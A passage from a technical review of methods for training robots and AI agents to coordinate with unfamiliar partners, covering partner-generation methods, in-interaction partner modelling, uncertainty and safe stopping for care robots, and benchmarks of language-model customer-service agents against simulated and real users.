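Wang and colleagues do train that separate policy. Their method, ROTATE, alternates between training partners and training the agent. They hold the agent fixed while they train a new partner to maximise regret under the competence requirement described earlier, and they also train a best response to that partner. They then add the partner to a store, train the agent with partners drawn from the store, and repeat.

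ROTATE trains its partners from scratch, so they can develop conventions that don't appear in any recording, whereas GOAT's partners are limited to behaviour that its autoencoder can express. However, nothing in ROTATE keeps its partners' behaviour similar to people's.

The store prevents the agent from forgetting how to handle earlier partners. Wang and colleagues draw from it evenly because some regret is impossible to remove, and favouring the partners with whom the agent does worst would waste practice on such cases. For example, two players might each have to grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they grab different ones. If one partner always takes the first object and another always takes the second, no agent can succeed every time with both.

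Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, take the opposite view. They train the agent against the least favourable mixture of partners:

max over πᴿ of min over w of Σⱼ wⱼ J(πᴿ, πⱼᴴ)

where the weights w add up to 1. This protects an agent whose designers do not know how common each kind of user will be. In cooking tasks, it proved more robust than self-play, fictitious play and best-response training. If the formula uses raw scores, however, one very poor partner can dominate the mixture, even if the agent already does as well with that partner as anyone could. Wang and colleagues leave combining their generator with adversarial selection to future work.

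In Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination, CoMeDi's average score was about as high as ROTATE's, but the averages hide a benefit of ROTATE, whose gains were spread more evenly over the 9 to 13 test partners in each task. Much of CoMeDi's score came from play with partners trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues used a human proxy but no real people, so it is unknown whether ROTATE's gains would be as even with human players.

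A cheaper approach does without separately trained partners. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, build each partner by randomly mixing the agent's own policy with random behaviour that favours certain actions. They then select partners using a measure of learnability based on variance. In a game that the pair either wins or loses, with probability p of winning, the variance is

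p(1 − p)

The variance in a pair's results is zero if the pair always wins or always loses, and largest when it wins half the time. Selecting partners for high variance therefore favours those with whom the agent sometimes succeeds and avoids easy partners and saboteurs. It does not require estimating the best achievable score.

Luck can distort a measure of this kind, though. If a partner tosses a coin to decide whether to block the kitchen, half of the games fail whatever the agent does. If the agent wins all the others, the variance is at its maximum even though the agent has nothing to learn, whereas true regret would correctly be zero.

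The 2026 version of *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork* reports strong results compared with methods with and without partner populations in a foraging game, Overcooked and a benchmark of unfamiliar kitchens. The paper's method can also select the kitchen and partner together.

### Partners who have to take a detour

A partner can become different in a structured way if something stops them from using their favourite strategy. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, published in May, create this effect by penalising partners for getting close to certain states. A state here means a whole situation, including where the players are and what they hold. The partner's reward becomes

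r̃ = r − α · Σ 1 / (‖s′ − s̃‖ + ε), summed over the blocked states s̃

where s′ is the state the pair reaches, α sets the size of the penalty and ε prevents division by zero. The partner still wants to deliver soup but has to find another way of doing so. The partner knows which states are blocked, and the agent does not. The agent practises with these partners about half the time and with copies of itself the rest of the time, always for the original reward.

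Blocking some states, such as picking up a plate, would ruin the task. The researchers therefore estimate ΔV, the expected reward lost to each block, and choose blocks with probability proportional to exp(−β ΔV). β starts at 0, so every state is equally likely to be blocked, and rises to 1, at which point a block that reduces expected reward by 2 units more than another is about one-seventh as likely to be chosen.

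The effect was clearest in a game where four players start in the middle of a grid and each must reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign the goals, so players trained separately usually clash. With unfamiliar partners, agents trained with state blocking averaged 957 points, compared with 236 for those trained with FCP, the next best method.

The next table shows average cross-play scores in four Overcooked kitchens. Each agent played with partners trained by the same method with different random seeds. E3T mixes random actions into its partners' policies, much as unsupervised partner design does, but without selecting for learnability. CEC trains a single self-play agent in many kitchens.

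| Training method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| FCP | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| MEP | 83 | 143 | 205 | 43 |
| E3T | 38 | 98 | 165 | 105 |
| GAMMA | 74 | 142 | 182 | 129 |
| CEC | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

State blocking used 30 million steps of practice, compared with 100 million for GAMMA and 3 billion for CEC. Kang and colleagues report that it also did best with partners trained by other methods. But they tuned its settings separately for each environment and ran the earlier methods from their official code, which may have given state blocking an advantage.

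The researchers then ran a study with 40 people in five kitchens. Agents trained with state blocking had the highest average score in every kitchen, the fewest collisions with people per soup delivered, and the highest ratings for how smoothly they worked with their partner.

### Varying the kitchen as well as the partner

In most of these experiments, the agent is trained and tested in the same kitchen, but a home robot would meet new people in new rooms. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, November 2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. Its method, CECP, first trains self-play agents in a large number of computer-generated kitchens. It then trains a new agent with six of these agents, saved at early, middle and late stages of training as in FCP, again in many kitchens.

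Varying the kitchen layout during training might alone make an agent more flexible, because it cannot memorise one route if the walls keep moving. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this is enough in a simple game where two players must meet at one of two goals. CEC, which varies only the environment, did well with new goal positions but earned less reward with new partners. When both were new, it earned about half as much as CECP. Agents trained by self-play or FCP in a fixed environment failed whenever the goals moved.

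The researchers kept the five standard Overcooked kitchens out of CECP's training, while agents trained by FCP, MEP and CoMeDi had practised in each of them. CECP still had the highest average cross-play score in those kitchens. It also beat CEC in 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, where the agents trained in a single kitchen could not perform at all.

Seventy-three people then played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than every other method in both layouts, and participants rated it the most adaptive and least frustrating. This is the stronger result for a practical robot because the agent had never played in either layout before.

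It is not yet clear which 2026 method works best with people. The human study by Zhang and colleagues left out GAMMA, GOAT and state blocking, and the one by Kang and colleagues left out GOAT and CECP.

### Training a care robot with people of different abilities

In physical care, the important differences between people include strength and size as well as strategy. In October 2026, Ban and colleagues varied strength and size when training a robot to help people out of a chair. They set the simulated person's strength by limiting the force of every joint, used two body sizes, and altered how the person moved with a random code.

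A scripted controller with access to each simulated person's exact position helped them up. The robot then learned from the successful attempts, using only depth-camera images and its own joint positions. Keeping only successes biases the data against the people who are hardest to help, so the researchers added recordings of people whose strengths and sizes had become underrepresented.

In the comparison described in the opening section, the robot trained with both strong and weak people had the highest success rate, closely followed by the one trained with weak people alone. All three robots were trained on the same number of recordings, so the mixed group's higher success rate was not due to extra data. Ban and colleagues suggest that the robot learns more from weaker people because they make the task more demanding. If so, training with difficult partners may matter more than training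 with varied ones.

The range is also simpler than real disability. Reducing the force of every joint by the same factor simulates a person who is weak all over. A person who has had a stroke may be weak on only one side, and would lean in a way that this range does not include.

Variety in simulation did not remove the need for real data either. When the researchers tried the robot on a manikin, its arms did not reliably rise high enough. They retrained it with five real demonstrations totalling less than six and a half minutes, and it then helped one able-bodied person to stand. It has not been tested with anyone who has a mobility impairment.

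### When more variety does not help

A generative model cannot make up for behaviour missing from its training data, as Liang and colleagues found in Multi-strategy Counter. An onion cook and a tomato cook can ruin each other's soup beyond repair there. CoMeDi's training discourages such pairings, so neither its population nor the autoencoder trained on that population learned to use tomatoes. The resulting agent scored 34.7 with people, compared with 88.3 for the agent whose autoencoder was trained on the MEP population.

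Blending does not solve this problem, because a code halfway between two onion cooks gives another onion cook, and a code halfway between a clockwise and an anticlockwise walker may give one that wavers between the two directions. Liang and colleagues support their claim of wider coverage with a two-dimensional map on which generated partners fill more space than the original ones. But random codes would spread out on such a map whether or not the partners they produced behaved like real people.

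Most of the partner populations described here also contain few of the lapses, tremors and changes of habit that real users show. An untrained network is an incompetent partner, but it chooses its actions at random, whereas a human beginner walks to the wrong counter and then corrects the mistake.

More variety can also be variety of the wrong kind. Zhang and colleagues measured how much each method's training partners differed from one another, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

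D = H(average of the partners' action probabilities) − average of H(each partner's action probabilities)

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If one partner always goes left and another always goes right, D is high. If both choose at random, D is zero, because they are unpredictable in the same way.

| Training partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | All five kitchens |
|---|---|---|---|
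| CECP | 0.245 | 0.334 | 0.299 |
| FCP | 0.384 | 0.377 | 0.309 |
| MEP | 0.409 | 0.366 | 0.336 |
| CoMeDi | 0.456 | 0.493 | 0.429 |

CECP had the least varied partners in both kitchens used for the human study, yet scored highest with people. CECP also trained in many kitchens and had a different network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of partner variety. Still, partner variety on this measure does not predict which agent will work best with people.

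Experiments within a single method support the same conclusion. When Kang and colleagues blocked states at random instead of avoiding the essential ones, the score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 119. Allowing more than one blocked state at a time also lowered the score there, although allowing two worked best in Coordination Ring. Ban and colleagues trained some simulated people with the variety reward alone. These people's joint angles varied by about 8 degrees, compared with 5 for the realistic ones, but their postures were ones no one would use to stand up. The researchers did not train a robot with them, so how much unrealistic variety harms a care robot remains untested.

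Finally, the agent has to be able to learn from the variety it gets. If it cannot tell its partners apart, it can at best learn one compromise for all of them. Knott and colleagues' agents did not generally benefit from a larger set of planners, possibly because the planners differed too much. Zhang and colleagues report that CEC's developers had tried varying both partners and kitchens with standard networks, but did not get good performance. CECP also trains the agent to predict the next state of the game from what has happened so far and the agent's own action. Predicting this accurately requires anticipating what the partner will do, so the network learns to represent the partner as well as the kitchen. Without this task, CECP's cross-play score was clearly lower. State blocking includes a similar task, predicting the partner's next action, and removing it lowered the score in Counter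 Circuit from 168 to 142.

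## Adapting to the person during the interaction

Instead of trying to prepare for everyone by training with a wide range of partners, an agent can work out what kind of partner a new person is during the interaction and adjust. For example, a robot scratching the middle of a patient's forearm might detect that the patient keeps turning the arm outwards, and move to the outer side. Traditional methods keep a list of partner types and update the probability of each one as the partner acts. According to *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), more recent methods train a neural network to summarise the partner's behaviour as a short code.

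### How PALM works

PALM (Prediction-based Assistive Latent eMbedding), which He and colleagues introduced in 2022, applies the second approach to physical care. Three networks learn together in simulation:

- The encoder reads the last four time steps of the interaction and outputs a code z, made up of four numbers.
- The robot's policy takes z and the current observation and chooses a movement.
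- The decoder takes z and predicts the person's next action, meaning how their body position will change.

The encoder and decoder minimise

‖ Dec(z) − aᴴₜ₊₁ ‖² + c · KL( Enc(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I) )

where τ is the recent history and aᴴₜ₊₁ is what the person does next. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second, weighted by c, is the same kind of penalty as in GAMMA's autoencoder, and it encourages similar people to have nearby codes.

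The networks have to learn together because the robot's movements affect what the person reveals. When He and colleagues trained the encoder first and then froze it, scores with unfamiliar people fell sharply, from 0.48 to 0.21 in the simplest itch task.

### Why predict actions?

Two earlier methods, LILI and RILI, learn their codes by predicting rewards, and LILI also predicts the robot's next observation. A real patient supplies no reward signal, so the robot cannot correct a reward-based code during use. Rewards are also ambiguous, because a low reward shows that the tool missed the itch but not on which side it missed.

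A third method, RMA, was built for walking robots, whose surroundings engineers can describe with numbers such as friction. It learns codes from these labels, then learns to estimate the codes from recent history. Which labels describe a person is much less clear. He and colleagues tried the itch's coordinates and the person's activity level, and also an arbitrary identity number for each simulated person. They suspect RMA generalised poorly because such labels carry little information about how someone behaves.

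A robot can observe a person's actions with a camera or motion tracker, and the actions need no labels. But behaviour that is hard to predict may be irrelevant to the task. With a decoder, much of the code could end up describing a patient's tremor, which affects the next movement but doesn't indicate where the patient itches.

### Tests with unfamiliar simulated people

He et al. left a gap in the training data and drew their test populations from it. In the reaching task, a two-jointed robot arm has to push a person, represented by a point, to a target only the person knows. On contact, the person pushes back at 90 degrees to the target's direction, so the robot can infer the target from the force. The 36 training people had targets in three quarters of the circle, and the 12 test people had targets in the remaining quarter.

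For itch scratching, the researchers divided the arm area into four equal parts, trained with itches in three and tested with itches in the fourth. They repeated this for three populations of increasing difficulty. The first had itches along a line, the second had itches anywhere on the arm area, and the third added three levels of activity. They describe the arm region as the held-out feature, so these results do not separately measure performance with an unfamiliar activity level.

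The table compares PALM with a recurrent network, which also reads recent history but has no separate code or prediction task. Rewards are scaled so that a reference robot with the hidden information would score 1.

| Task | PALM, familiar people | Recurrent network, familiar people | PALM, unfamiliar people | Recurrent network, unfamiliar people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
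| Itch, along a line | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Itch, anywhere | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Itch, anywhere, mixed activity | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

PALM lost about half its reward with unfamiliar people in the reaching task and about a third in the simplest itch task. The recurrent network lost more in both. In the simplest itch task, it had scored slightly higher than PALM with familiar people, so a designer who tested only with them would have chosen the less robust robot.

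Action prediction explains only part of PALM's advantage. Without the prediction loss, PALM still scored 0.50 with unfamiliar people in the simplest itch task, twice the recurrent network's score. The main remaining difference between the two is that PALM's policy also receives the current observation directly, which probably accounts for most of the gain in that task. Prediction seems to matter more in the reaching task, where removing it lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.30.

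The gap in the reaching task is also fairly mild. The missing quarter has trained directions on both sides, and PALM arranges its codes in a ring, so it can place a new person between people from its training data. Someone who pushed in a direction unrelated to the target would be much harder to place.

### Updating the encoder during use

The robot can also keep training the encoder with a new person, because the prediction loss needs only observations and actions. In the experiments, it worked with the same person for 2,500 time steps, or 150 seconds. It then took between one and five small training steps, leaving the policy unchanged, and kept the version of the encoder with the lowest loss.

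Scores rose in all four tasks, from 0.38 to 0.43 in reaching but by only 0.01 to 0.03 in the itch tasks. In reaching, the updated robot's scores had a standard deviation of 0.13 across the three training runs, so the evidence of a benefit is weak. The method could also fail even when lower prediction error shows that the encoder describes the person better, because the frozen policy was not trained to use the altered codes.

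### Recognising a partner's strategy

*Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents TALENTS, a method for identifying which known strategy a new partner is following in Overcooked. TALENTS learns codes from games between simulated cooks and groups the codes into clusters. A single agent then learns a different response to each cluster. During play, the agent uses each cluster to predict the partner's next action and gives more weight to the clusters whose predictions are accurate.

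TALENTS averaged 431 points over four kitchens with 12 held-out simulated partners. GAMMA, which doesn't identify its partners during play, averaged 323. TALENTS did worst in Forced Coordination, where it scored 28 points and an agent trained as a single best response to the whole population scored 70. Li and colleagues suspect that flexibility hurts performance in a kitchen that requires a strict division of labour.

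They also recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. TALENTS scored significantly higher than both GAMMA and the single best-response agent. People rated TALENTS as significantly more fluent and trustworthy than the best-response agent, but the paper reports no such difference between TALENTS and GAMMA. The researchers excluded inactive players and those who failed attention checks. The published statistics imply that about 86 people remained in the score analysis and 64 in the ratings.

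*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) adapts to a partner without assigning them a type. Its Coordination Transformer takes complete records of the last five games with the partner, along with the current situation, and outputs an action. It learned by imitating 36 specialist agents, each trained with a different partner. Its weights stay fixed during use, and it adapts because the records it receives change.

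CooT averaged 57% of what a specialist would have earned with the same unfamiliar partners, compared with 44% for HSP, a single agent trained with partners who have hidden preferences. Its lead was largest in a kitchen with several recipes, where it averaged 46 points and the next best method averaged 30. In the ordinary Coordination Ring kitchen, it did no better than HSP. In a study with 36 people, CooT averaged 63.5 points and the next best method 53.0, and half the participants chose CooT as the best partner. Participants rated its adaptivity only slightly higher than that of the next best method, at 3.1 against 2.9.

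The comparisons in *CooT* are also relevant to PALM's design. An agent that compressed past games into a code did worse overall than HSP, and so did one that tried to match each new partner to an identity from training. Wang and colleagues conclude that compression causes failures. But they trained the code to reconstruct whole games instead of predicting the partner's next action, so the result does not rule out PALM's approach. The weaker performance of identity matching fits He and colleagues' argument against labels.

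In Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the agent chooses from a set of specialist policies. "Theory of mind" here means predicting what the partner intends to do next, such as fetching an onion from a particular pile. The researchers group training partners by how well they work together:

s(A, B) = [ J(A, B) + J(B, A) ] / [ J(A, A) + J(B, B) ]

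If two pairs of cooks each score 200 with their own partners and 50 after swapping partners, the similarity is 100/400, or 0.25. Each cluster gets a specialist policy and its own model of partners' intentions, and a general model learns from all the clusters. At every step, the agent picks the specialist whose cluster model has most closely matched the general model.

This method matched or beat a single best-response agent in six of seven kitchens when players could see everything, and in all seven when they could not. Its advantage grew with the number of training partners. All the partners were simulated, so these results don't show how well it would recognise people's behaviour. Better recognition also did not guarantee a better score, since a rival method chose the same action as the partner's original teammate more often but scored lower on average.

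### When the partner changes midway

An agent that has become certain about its partner may be slow to notice a change. TALENTS avoids this with a rule called fixed share, which never lets the weight of any type get close to zero. With K types, let wⱼ be the current weight of type j and pⱼ the probability that type j gave to the action the partner actually took. The update has two steps:

vⱼ = wⱼ · pⱼ^η / Σₖ wₖ · pₖ^η

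new wⱼ = (1 − α) · vⱼ + α / K

The first step shifts weight toward types that predict more accurately, and η controls how strongly. When η = 1, this step is Bayes' rule. The second step redistributes a small share α of the total weight equally among all types.

Suppose there are two types of partner, A and B, and each takes its own typical action with probability 0.8 and the other's with probability 0.2. A partner takes A's typical action for 100 steps and then switches to B's. Under Bayes' rule alone, the agent needs 101 more steps before it favours B, but with α = 0.05 it needs three. When Li and colleagues switched partners halfway through a game, a version of TALENTS without the second step failed to recognise the new partner, and its reward dropped in the second half.

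CooT adjusts more slowly because the old partner's games stay in its record until new ones replace them. After a switch to a partner with different habits, it took between one and six games, 3.7 on average, to reach its usual score with the new partner. Average reward rose from 34 with one past game in the record to 41 with five, then fell to 36 with seven. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to outdated evidence.

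Ni and colleagues describe the same trade-off. A shorter window of evidence lets an agent respond to changes faster but makes it less reliable at identifying a steady partner. Longer windows generally did better in their tests, but none included a deliberate switch of partner. For a patient who tires over an afternoon, the best window could be much shorter.

### When no known type fits

None of these methods can detect a partner who fits none of the agent's types. Suppose an agent has two types, A and B, and a new partner's actions are very improbable under both, with a probability of 0.02 per step under A and 0.01 under B. If the types start with equal weights, then after ten steps Bayes' rule gives A a weight of 2¹⁰/(2¹⁰ + 1), or 99.9%, even though A has predicted the partner badly throughout. The weights have to add up to 1, so they measure only how well each type fits compared with the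 other.

Li and colleagues state that with a truly novel partner, the agent does no worse than the best response to the closest known strategy. This offers limited reassurance, because fixed share's guarantees cover how well the types predict actions, not how much reward the agent earns, and that response may still be wrong for the partner. The theory-of-mind method can also fail with unfamiliar people, because it compares its models with each other rather than with what the partner did. If the general model misreads such a person, a cluster model that makes the same mistake will look like a match.

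He and colleagues acknowledge that PALM works best with people similar to those in training. They expect it to fail with an adversarial person because it has no safe policy to fall back on. In their later study, PALM did poorly on area under the natural-adversarial frontier, which is consistent with that expectation.

One remedy is to monitor how well the best type predicts the partner's actions, as well as which type is best. In the example above, this check could trigger an alarm because even under A the partner's actions have a probability of only 0.02. *GUIDER* (2026) describes a 2021 method of this kind, in which a robot checks whether any intention it knows still explains the user's behaviour and hands back control when its confidence drops. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes another, SARI, which hands back control when the user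 attempts an unfamiliar task. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Human-Robot Interaction* (Ribeiro, Antypas and colleagues, 2026) presents MADRI, which uses a network trained to reconstruct video features and looks for moments that the network reconstructs badly. Adding the robot's own sensor readings and a map of how objects relate improved detection.

False alarms limit the value of any such monitor. Suppose that 1 session in 500 contains behaviour the robot cannot handle, and that a monitor catches every such case but also raises an alarm in 5% of ordinary sessions. In 10,000 sessions, it would raise about 20 correct alarms and 499 false ones. This false alarm rate may be acceptable if an alarm causes a two-second pause, but not if it ends the session or calls a nurse.

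### Withholding help when uncertain

*When to Act* (Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle, 2026) measures the downside of this caution. The system it describes is intended for a device that steadies the movements of people with tremor or poor coordination. From two seconds of gaze, hand and scene data, the system predicts which of 21 kinds of action, such as cutting or pouring, the user is about to begin. It helps only if its confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise follows the user's movement without assisting.

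Raw confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 40 percentage points on average. Adjusting it using separate recordings reduced the difference to 4 points. If the remaining error above a threshold τ is at most ε, at least a fraction τ − ε of the assisted actions will be correct.

The next table converts their approximate results into outcomes per 100 opportunities to help.

| Setting | Correct help | Wrong help | No help |
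|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Balanced | 32.5 | 17.5 | 50 |
| Cautious | 20 | 5 | 75 |

The cautious setting prevents more than nine tenths of the wrong help but also half of the correct help. If withholding help does no harm in itself, the cautious setting is better than the balanced one whenever a wrong action does more harm than a correct one does good. The harm is plausibly greater than the good for a device that could push someone off balance.

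The figures come from replaying recordings of people cooking, and nobody wore the device. The people in the test were not in the training data, but Gaus and colleagues note that their movements were smooth, unlike those of the intended users. A tremor could make the adjusted confidence unreliable again, so the threshold offers the intended users the least protection.

### Asking the person

A robot that is unsure what someone wants can ask. KnowNo, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), turns this into a statistical rule. The robot builds a set of possible actions that is large enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. It acts if the set contains one action and asks for help if it contains several. The guarantee assumes that new cases are statistically interchangeable with those used for calibration. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out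 that this is less plausible when decisions follow one another. A new kind of user would break the assumption. The set could then contain only a wrong action, which the robot would take without asking.

In *Casper* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a user steers a mobile robot by hand while a vision-language model predicts the user's goal in the background. The system runs the model several times and proposes an action aloud only if enough of the predictions agree. The user then accepts or rejects the proposal.

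Thirteen able-bodied people tried the system on three household tasks. They succeeded 76.4% of the time with no assistance and 88.9% with CASPER. With two older forms of assistance, which inferred the target from the robot's distance to objects or from the user's past inputs, they succeeded only 40.3% and 45.0%. Assistance that guessed badly was therefore much worse than none. Tasks took 219 seconds on average with CASPER and 256 without assistance, so asking did not add time overall. CASPER's confidence check can still fail, since several runs of the same model may agree on the same mistake.

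A robot can raise its success rate just by asking the person more questions, but questions are a burden. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the success rate along with how often the robot intervenes or asks, the detector, and the calibration data.

### Stopping safely

A robot can also keep a safe stop available without knowing what the person is doing. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that, at every control step, plans one step of the intended movement followed by a complete stop. The system carries out the plan only if the robot cannot touch any region the person might reach in that time. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed the check, which also ends in a stop.

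The usual safety standard assumes that any part of the body can move at 2 metres per second in any direction, which makes the robot stop often. Thumm and colleagues instead predict the person's movement and surround each joint with a region calibrated to contain it 99.99% of the time. The median region was 7.6 times smaller than under the standard assumption.

Two monitors check whether the camera image and the recent movement look familiar. When an image looks unfamiliar, the system substitutes the pose it had predicted for that moment. This reduced the share of moments with too few valid recent poses from 16.6% to 12.6%. Even so, in recordings of ordinary activities, the system accepted a new prediction only 75% of the time. Each prediction covers just 0.4 seconds, so old ones can bridge only short gaps.

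The monitors did little to improve safety in this test. They removed only 2 of the 436 cases in which the person moved outside the predicted region, so nearly all the dangerous errors occurred on inputs that looked familiar. The monitors had seemed excellent in easier tests, which used pictures of tigers and movements with shuffled frames.

The researchers estimate fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, but this applies to a setting where the person is in the robot's path for about 2.3 minutes an hour. They also excluded recorded movements faster than 2 metres per second, and a violent spasm might be that fast. The version they tested forbids all contact, so the robot could not scratch a person's itch.

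Stopping is not always safe. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a walking robot that falls over if it freezes in mid-stride. Similarly, if a robot helping someone out of a chair froze halfway, it would leave the person half standing, so lowering them back into the seat might be better. *Physical AI* adds that a robot needs a safe way to wait when it calls for human help that could arrive too late. Designers therefore have to choose a fallback for each stage of a task and test it with people who cannot support themselves if the robot lets go.

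## Simulated and real users of language-model assistants

Language-model assistants help people through conversation, and many can also use tools, such as a shop's order system. An assistant learns what a person wants mainly from their messages, so an unusual way of asking can mislead it, much as an unusual arm movement can mislead a care robot. Developers mostly test these assistants with a user simulator, a language model that plays the user. Simulated users are cheap and always available, but studies with real people suggest that most simulated users are unrealistically easy to help.

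### A customer-service task from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used test with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. Each task has a written instruction given only to the simulated customer. The agent gets a policy document and tools for looking up and changing records in a database.

In one task, the customer, Yusuf Rossi, wants to exchange two items from an order for a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one with no backlight. According to the instruction, he is also detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

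With GPT-4o as the agent, Yusuf gives his order number and says he would like to make a couple of exchanges. The agent asks for his email address. He prefers not to share it and gives his name and postcode instead, which the policy allows. When the agent asks for details, he describes only the keyboard. The agent finds that the version he wants is out of stock and offers two others. He picks the one with no backlight and confirms, and the agent submits the exchange. Then he brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one and he confirms again, but the system rejects this second exchange.

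The order can no longer be exchanged because the first exchange changed its status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The policy includes a warning about this and requires the agent to collect all the items before submitting anything. The agent had heard about "a couple of exchanges" but never asked about the other one. It hands the case to a human colleague with a note that wrongly lists the order as still "delivered".

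Yusuf was not being difficult. Yao and colleagues point out that he agreed to the first exchange without knowing the rule, and that real customers don't know such rules either.

The agent earns a reward of 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and its messages contain all the information the customer asked for. Otherwise it earns 0, as Yusuf's agent does even though he got his keyboard.

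The simulated customer words things differently each time, so an agent may pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k attempts at a task all succeed. If c of n attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts has a pass^4 of 1/5, or 0.2. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the shop tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If all tasks had been equally hard, eight successes in a row would have happened only about 2% of the time. The agent must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

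According to *J-tau* (2026), some of the test's tasks are unsolvable or have more than one right outcome, and the method of combining results inflates some models' scores. Comparisons between customers on the same tasks are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute scores.

### Customers who do not cooperate

A departure in conversation can take many forms. Yusuf might have been vague about what was wrong with the keyboard, lost patience, wandered off the subject, given the wrong order number or tried to cheat the shop. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) simulated four kinds of difficult customer, drawing on marketing research and logs of real chats. A separate component tracked what the customer had conveyed, so that the agent would eventually receive everything it needed. The researchers reran any conversation in which it did not.

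The study tested five language models as agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 tasks from MultiWOZ, which involve booking restaurants, hotels, taxis and trains. The table shows how much each behaviour lowered the success rate compared with the rate for a cooperative customer, averaged over the five models.

| Behaviour | What the customer does | Loss on MultiWOZ | Loss on τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
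| Unavailable service | Asks for things the tools cannot do, such as reserving a window seat | 13% | 11% |
| Digression | Chats about unrelated topics and complains if the agent ignores them | 31% | 28% |
| Impatience | Gets angry after failures or delays, then stays cynical | 8% | 13% |
| Incomplete messages | Writes a few words, or sends a message before finishing it | 24% | 11% |

Digression did the most harm, because agents more often failed to make a booking or a necessary tool call. The weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, tended to ignore the small talk, which led to complaints that used up its 30 steps. Impatient customers made all five models apologise much more often, which also used up steps. Incomplete messages led agents to invent details for their tool calls in MultiWOZ but hardly ever in τ-bench, where agents can see the instructions for every tool from the start.

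The success rate of the strongest model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell by no more than 5% on MultiWOZ with any single behaviour, but fell much further when a customer showed two at once. It was 92.7% with cooperative customers, 89.3% with those who digressed, 88.2% with those who sent incomplete messages, and 76.1% with those who did both. The researchers tried six pairs of behaviours on each test set, and in ten of the twelve cases the loss was larger than the sum of the two separate losses. Testing one difficult behaviour at a time can therefore make an agent look more robust than it is.

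### Training with difficult customers

Shim and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on successful MultiWOZ conversations. After training only on conversations with cooperative customers, it succeeded 91.6% of the time with them, 73.0% with customers who sent incomplete messages and 61.2% with customers who asked for unavailable services. Adding equal amounts of all four difficult behaviours to the training data raised these figures to 93.5%, 78.4% and 85.7%. But the same simulator produced the training and test customers, so the gain with real people could be smaller.

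*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) found no such benefit when part of each simulated user's reply was lost before it reached the agent. Agents trained with these users served them no better than agents trained with users whose full replies arrived. The lost information affected the reward, and asking more questions recovered little of it. Training with a difficult partner helps only if the agent can learn a better response. Shim and colleagues' customers always supply the missing information in the end, so an agent can learn to wait or ask for it.

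### The same tasks with real people

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two agents whose published scores differ by a few points could therefore switch ranks if their developers used different simulators.

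The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. Each person did four tasks from a set of 18. To sort these tasks into six levels of difficulty, the researchers had run each one five times with a simulated customer and counted the successes. They measured the mismatch between real and simulated customers with

E = Σᵢ wᵢ | sᵢ(people) − sᵢ(simulated) |

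where sᵢ is the success rate at level i and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%. The simulated average is fixed by design, since the six levels of simulated success run evenly from 0% to 100%. Within levels, however, the simulated and human success rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated attempts.

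Chance explains some of this mismatch. A task with a true success rate of 30% will fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may not have been very hard. Another five simulated attempts would probably also have produced a few successes.

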